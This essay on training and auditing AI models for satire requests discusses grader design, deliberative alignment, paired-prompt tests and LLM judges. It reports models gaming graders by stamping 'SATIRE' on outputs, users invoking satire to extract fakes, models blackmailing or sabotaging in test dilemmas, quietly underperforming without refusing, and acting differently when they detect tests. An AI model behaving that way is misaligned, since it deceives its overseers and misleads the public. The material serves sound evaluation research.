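A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets very little. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by declining clearly and offering a good alternative, so training encourages the model to do better than a flat refusal.

OpenAI tested safe-completions training on two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. The safe-completions version was safer on ambiguous prompts, which could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on the ambiguous prompts and 10 on the malicious ones, but those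 two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

Those scores came from a grading model, so OpenAI also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, the reviewers found the safe-completions answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the other answer 30 per cent of the time. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completions answers and 87 per cent of the others safe.

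Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On questions about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. An assistant whose failures with satire were as mild might let through a spoof that makes someone ring the council, but seldom one that stops them from voting.

Yuan and colleagues report results for illicit acts, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but not separately for satire, so the method's effect on Requests A and B must be inferred. A safety grader would find nothing objectionable in the notice about pigeon permits. The model should write it in full, and the reward would depend on how well it did so.

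The result for the polling-day alert depends on the policy's wording. The test in OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". That works for bomb-making, where the answer would give the user knowledge they lack. But anyone can type a one-line alert, so a grader applying this test might well rate it as safe. The grader would be more likely to rate a fake recording of the returning officer as unsafe, because few people could make one alone. A policy for spoofs would also have to cover what a stranger would believe and do after reading one. The bare alert would then score close to 0 for safety, and the model would get a higher reward for writing the headline about finding Tuesday.

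*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative method that keeps a model's existing refusals but steers their content towards explanations and alternatives. If the model already refused Request B, the satirist would presumably get a refusal with an offer of a sketch, and would have to ask again for a headline.

### What the grader reads

Both grading models in OpenAI's safe-completions receive the user's prompt as well as the answer, although OpenAI describes the method as centred on the output. When the prompt includes "this is for my satire page", the grader's input identifies the alert as a joke, information that a voter who gets a copy doesn't have.

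Invented scores for three possible answers to Request B illustrate how the safety grader's context can change which answer training favours. The helpfulness grader gives the bare alert 1.0, the headline about finding Tuesday 0.8, and a refusal that offers a sketch 0.4. A safety grader that has the chat and credits the satire claim gives the alert 0.9 and the other two 1.0. The rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, so training favours the alert. A safety grader that has only the output gives the alert 0.1. The rewards become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4, so training favours the headline.

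Over thousands of such examples, the grader that sees the chat would teach the model that the word "satire" makes a bare alert acceptable, and liars could use the same word. The grader that sees only the output would give the alert the same safety score whatever the user said. The helpfulness grader still has to read the chat, because it can't otherwise judge whether the output is what the user asked for.

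A safety grader that reads only the output will miss some liars who reveal their intent in the chat. If a user says he wants to keep a party's supporters at home and asks for a posting schedule, the schedule alone looks harmless. A developer could therefore use two safety graders, one that reads only the output and one that also reads the chat, and keep the lower score. The pigeon notice would pass both, the bare alert would fail the first, and the schedule would fail the second. However, honest users would suffer from both graders' mistakes. If each grader wrongly fails 5 per cent of good spoofs, and they fail different ones, about one satirist in ten will get a worse answer than she should.

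The model might also learn to get high scores by putting "SATIRE" at the top of everything. The developer can prevent this by giving the grader incomplete copies, such as the headline alone, a cropped picture, or the text without its disclaimers. A piece would then score well only if its main claim was recognisably a joke or harmless if believed.

### Rules and the reasons for them

A model also needs to apply its training to spoofs that nobody anticipated, and one approach is to teach it the written policy. OpenAI does this through deliberative alignment, which it introduced in December 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models. As Yuan and colleagues explain, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy and records how it reasons from the policy to an answer. Another model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining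 reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the rules. Safe-completions kept this stage but replaced the choice between complying and refusing with the three kinds of response.

A model that reasons from a policy still depends on what the policy covers. A rule against false information about when and how to vote covers Request B but not a fake notice telling a town to boil its tap water.

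Anthropic has had some success teaching models the reasons behind good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

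A different set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

For satire, an example could show the assistant telling a user that it moved the joke into the headline because followers may forward the alert to people who have never seen the page and could miss the vote. A model that learned this reason might apply it to the boil-water notice without a rule about water. But blackmail in a fictional office is very different from satire, so the developer would have to test whether the reasoning carries over, for example by training the model only on voting spoofs and checking how it handles fake drug recalls.

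Such training may well disappoint. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, Lindsey (December 2026) said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results from Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training generalises better than the obvious kind but warned that their tests covered a limited set of failures.

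Training is difficult partly because the same examples can teach different lessons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they trained on beforehand. Satire is especially prone to this problem. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 model answers to requests for spoofs, and 950 of them are harmless jokes about subjects like pigeon permits. All three positions recommend writing these, so the 950 answers don't show the model whether to credit the user, judge the output as a stranger would, or make the satire visible. Only the other 50, which concern believable spoofs with serious consequences, can teach it which position to follow.

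### A paired-prompt test

The simplest way to test whether the word "satire" changes an answer is to remove it and ask again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used edits of this kind to explain surprising behaviour by AI models in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They also found that AI agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted the effects of the edits no better than agents with only the transcript. An auditor should therefore run the comparison instead of relying on someone's interpretation of a single answer.

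Each test request would come in three versions that differ only in the stated purpose. One gives no purpose, one says the piece is for a satire page, and one says it is for a news page whose readers will take it as fact. The auditor would also vary how obvious the satire is, by making the central claim absurd or believable, and make the harm to anyone who believes it either small (a wasted phone call) or large (a lost vote). Finally, each request would be repeated with the political parties swapped, so that a fake notice telling one party's supporters they can vote by text, for instance, would also be written for the other party's supporters. This gives 24 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 2).

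For each answer, the auditor records whether the assistant complied in full, complied with changes, asked a question or declined. This record isn't enough, because a model can withhold help without refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, which is about chance. The result was preliminary and the model is old, but an assistant that doubted a user's claim of satire might similarly write a weak joke without saying why. People who don't know which purpose the user stated should therefore also rate how funny the pieces are.

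The auditor then runs a blind reading. Readers get the output without the chat, the caption or any removable label, mixed in with genuine notices. The genuine notices let the auditor spot readers who disbelieve everything, since their answers would make every spoof look obvious. Asking readers what they would do next works better than asking whether the notice is true, because the second question makes people suspicious. A reader who says she would go to the polling station on Wednesday has taken the alert literally, even if she would have called it false when asked directly.

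The table gives invented results for three assistants, each following one of the positions, on requests for believable spoofs that could do serious harm. Compliance includes writing a changed version that is still usable as a joke. The last column multiplies compliance for "satire" requests by the belief rate to give the chance that a request produces a piece that a given blind reader believes.

| What the assistant does | Complies, no purpose | Complies, "satire" | Complies, "news" | Credit gap | Blind readers who believe the "satire" pieces | Compliance × belief |
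|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the stated purpose | 30% | 90% | 5% | 60 points | 50% | 45% |
| Judges the output as a stranger would | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 50% | 2.5% |
| Makes the satire visible | 30% | 90% | 5% | 60 points | 4% | 3.6% |

An auditor can easily tell the three assistants apart by measuring both compliance and whether readers believe the output. Measuring only compliance would not distinguish crediting the purpose from making the satire visible, and measuring only belief would not distinguish crediting the purpose from judging the output alone. Making the satire visible fools slightly more readers than refusing nearly everything, but it turns away only 10 per cent of the people who say they are satirists instead of 95 per cent.

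A credit gap is therefore not a fault in itself, but it is harder to defend on harmless, absurd requests where, under all three positions, the assistant should comply whether or not the user gives a reason. If an assistant wrote the pigeon notice for 98 per cent of people who mentioned satire and 80 per cent of people who didn't, it would be penalising users for not explaining an obvious joke.

The mirrored requests also test whether an assistant credits the user's stated purpose equally for targets on the left and the right, which existing comparisons of the two don't measure. An assistant might refuse jokes about both parties equally often when the user gives no purpose, yet accept "it's satire" more readily when the target is a conservative. The blind readers should come from both parties, because people may be quicker to believe an absurd story about politicians they dislike.

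### How many prompts and readers

Small samples can easily produce a credit gap by chance. Suppose an assistant complies with 80 per cent of requests when the user gives no purpose and 90 per cent when the user mentions satire. An auditor might accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap where none exists (5 per cent significance) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one (80 per cent power). The number of prompts needed in each group is roughly

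*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two compliance rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance and power. With 0.8 and 0.9, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or 196, so the auditor needs about 200 prompts per group. Filling all 24 combinations would take 4,800.

Comparing two credit gaps takes more prompts than measuring one, because four compliance rates are uncertain instead of two. To find out whether the gap is 10 points larger for jokes about one party than for jokes about the other, the auditor would need about 400 prompts per group. The prompts must also use different jokes, because the auditor would learn much less about satire in general from ten jokes reworded 20 times each than from 200 separate jokes. Using the same jokes in every version of the test helps, since the auditor can then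 see directly which answers changed.

Testing with human readers is slower and more expensive than testing with prompts, and the most serious subjects need the most readers. If 300 people read a fake evacuation notice and none of them believes it, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 people would. If only 20 people read it and none believed it, the auditor could not rule out that more than 1 in 10 would.

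### What existing audits have found

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their own developers' published rules. An AI model wrote prompts to test each rule, and the researchers selected 20 per rule, or 2,360 in all, for 16 models from six developers. In the main comparison, each developer's model also judged its own answers. Anthropic's model followed its developer's rules 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. These are 2025 models, and the scores don't rank the companies on a common standard because each company's rules were different.

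Twenty prompts per rule can give a fairly reliable average over dozens of rules, but they are too few for a single comparison. With 20 prompts per group, an auditor would miss the difference between rates of 80 and 90 per cent about six times in seven. Such an audit could therefore include a rule about satire and still not detect a gap in how often the assistant credits claims of satire from different groups.

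In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in the rules themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that put two reasonable values in conflict and gave them to 12 models. One request was for an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-olds who shoplift. This resembles a satirist's request for a deadpan piece with no disclaimer. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values.

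The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Where OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly, all five broke OpenAI's Model Spec 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed little. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to contradictions or ambiguities in the document. A developer could use this method to find where its rules on satire are unclear. If half of its models wrote the polling-day alert and half refused, the rules would need another example. Agreement would prove less, because every model might believe the user and write the alert.

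Anthropic has released two tools that could run much of the paired-prompt test. Bloom, from December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour, generates many situations that might bring it out, and measures how often it occurs. It would suit measuring the credit gap. Petri has an AI auditor hold longer conversations with a model, playing the user and simulating any tools, while another model scores the transcript. It would suit testing how a model responds to a liar who tries to remove the joke through a series of small edits. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the conversations more realistic.

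Researchers already use Petri to check whether a fix works outside the test it was designed for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train models to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also worked in Petri's longer conversations. A developer that trained its assistant on the paired prompts would need a similar check.

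No published audit appears to measure the credit gap for satire. Nor does anyone seem to have shown an assistant's spoofs to blind readers and compared how often they were believed, depending on what the user had told the assistant. The most important missing experiment would do both with believable spoofs about serious subjects, because it could show whether calling a request satire leads the assistant to write a better joke or a more convincing fake.

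### When the judge is a model

Models can conveniently judge thousands of answers, but they can apply a rule too literally. In SpecEval, OpenAI's rules required the assistant to prevent imminent harm while giving only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR would have prevented the harm. A judge that applied a rule against false voting information just as literally might fail the joke that the election office has moved polling day to 31 February, because the statement is false.

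Judges also disagree with each other. The three models that Zhang and colleagues used to assess compliance with the Model Spec agreed in pairs only about 70 per cent of the time. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is easier to judge whether an assistant wrote a spoof at all than whether it followed a long document, but even moderate error makes a difference between groups harder to detect. If a judge mislabels 15 per cent of answers in both groups, a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 7, and the auditor needs about 600 prompts per group instead of 200.

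The judge's errors would be worse if they depended on the user's stated purpose. A model that reads "satire" in the request may be more likely to call the answer acceptable, which would distort the gap the auditor wants to measure. The auditor can avoid this by deleting the stated purpose from the transcript before the judge reads it.

A model can also be a poor substitute for a blind reader, because it has more information than most voters about some subjects and less than locals about others. The auditor should give the same few hundred outputs to people and to the model, then compare the share of people who believe them with the model's estimate for each subject and country. If the model estimates that 3 per cent of people would believe the fake drug recalls and 20 per cent do, the auditor should use human readers for drug recalls.

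### When the model notices the test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Hundreds of requests for fake election notices, each paired with a copy that switches the political side, could look very much like a test. If the model became equally cautious in every version, the auditor would underestimate compliance but might still get a roughly correct estimate of how much the satire claim raises it. But a request with a believable story about a satire page may look more natural than the same request with no explanation. Part of the measured difference would then come from how real each version seemed.

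Reading the model's answers won't always reveal the problem. Research on Anthropic's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, found that a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language can detect awareness of being tested even when the model never mentions it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the method put this awareness above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the models hadn't mentioned it at all. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

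An auditor can make the test less conspicuous by starting from real requests, with the users' permission, and changing only the line that states their purpose. Each request should go into a separate conversation, with ordinary spelling mistakes and unrelated chat left in. The assistant may still recognise the test, so the auditor can also compare the results with a sample of real traffic to see whether compliance is much higher outside the test.

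### What the company's logs leave out

To measure how much a claim of satire affects whether its assistant complies, a company would have to rerun real requests with the claim added or removed. Comparing compliance rates in existing traffic isn't enough, because users who mention satire also ask for different things from users who don't.

The company's logs usually stop when the user copies the text or downloads the picture, so the company can't tell from them whether the user was lying or whether an honest piece lost its framing. Knowing the first would help it estimate the deceiver share, *d*, and knowing the second would help it estimate the stripping rate, *s*. The company can estimate the belief rate, *b*, from blind readings, but it can't use them to estimate how many strangers will see a copy without the framing.

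An exception is an assistant that publishes the piece itself, such as the satirical magazine's writing tool. The magazine could let researchers trace public copies of everything it published for a few months, which would show how often its work circulates without its context. Researchers couldn't use the same method to estimate how many users falsely claim to be writing satire, because people who lie about running a satire page are unlikely to volunteer.
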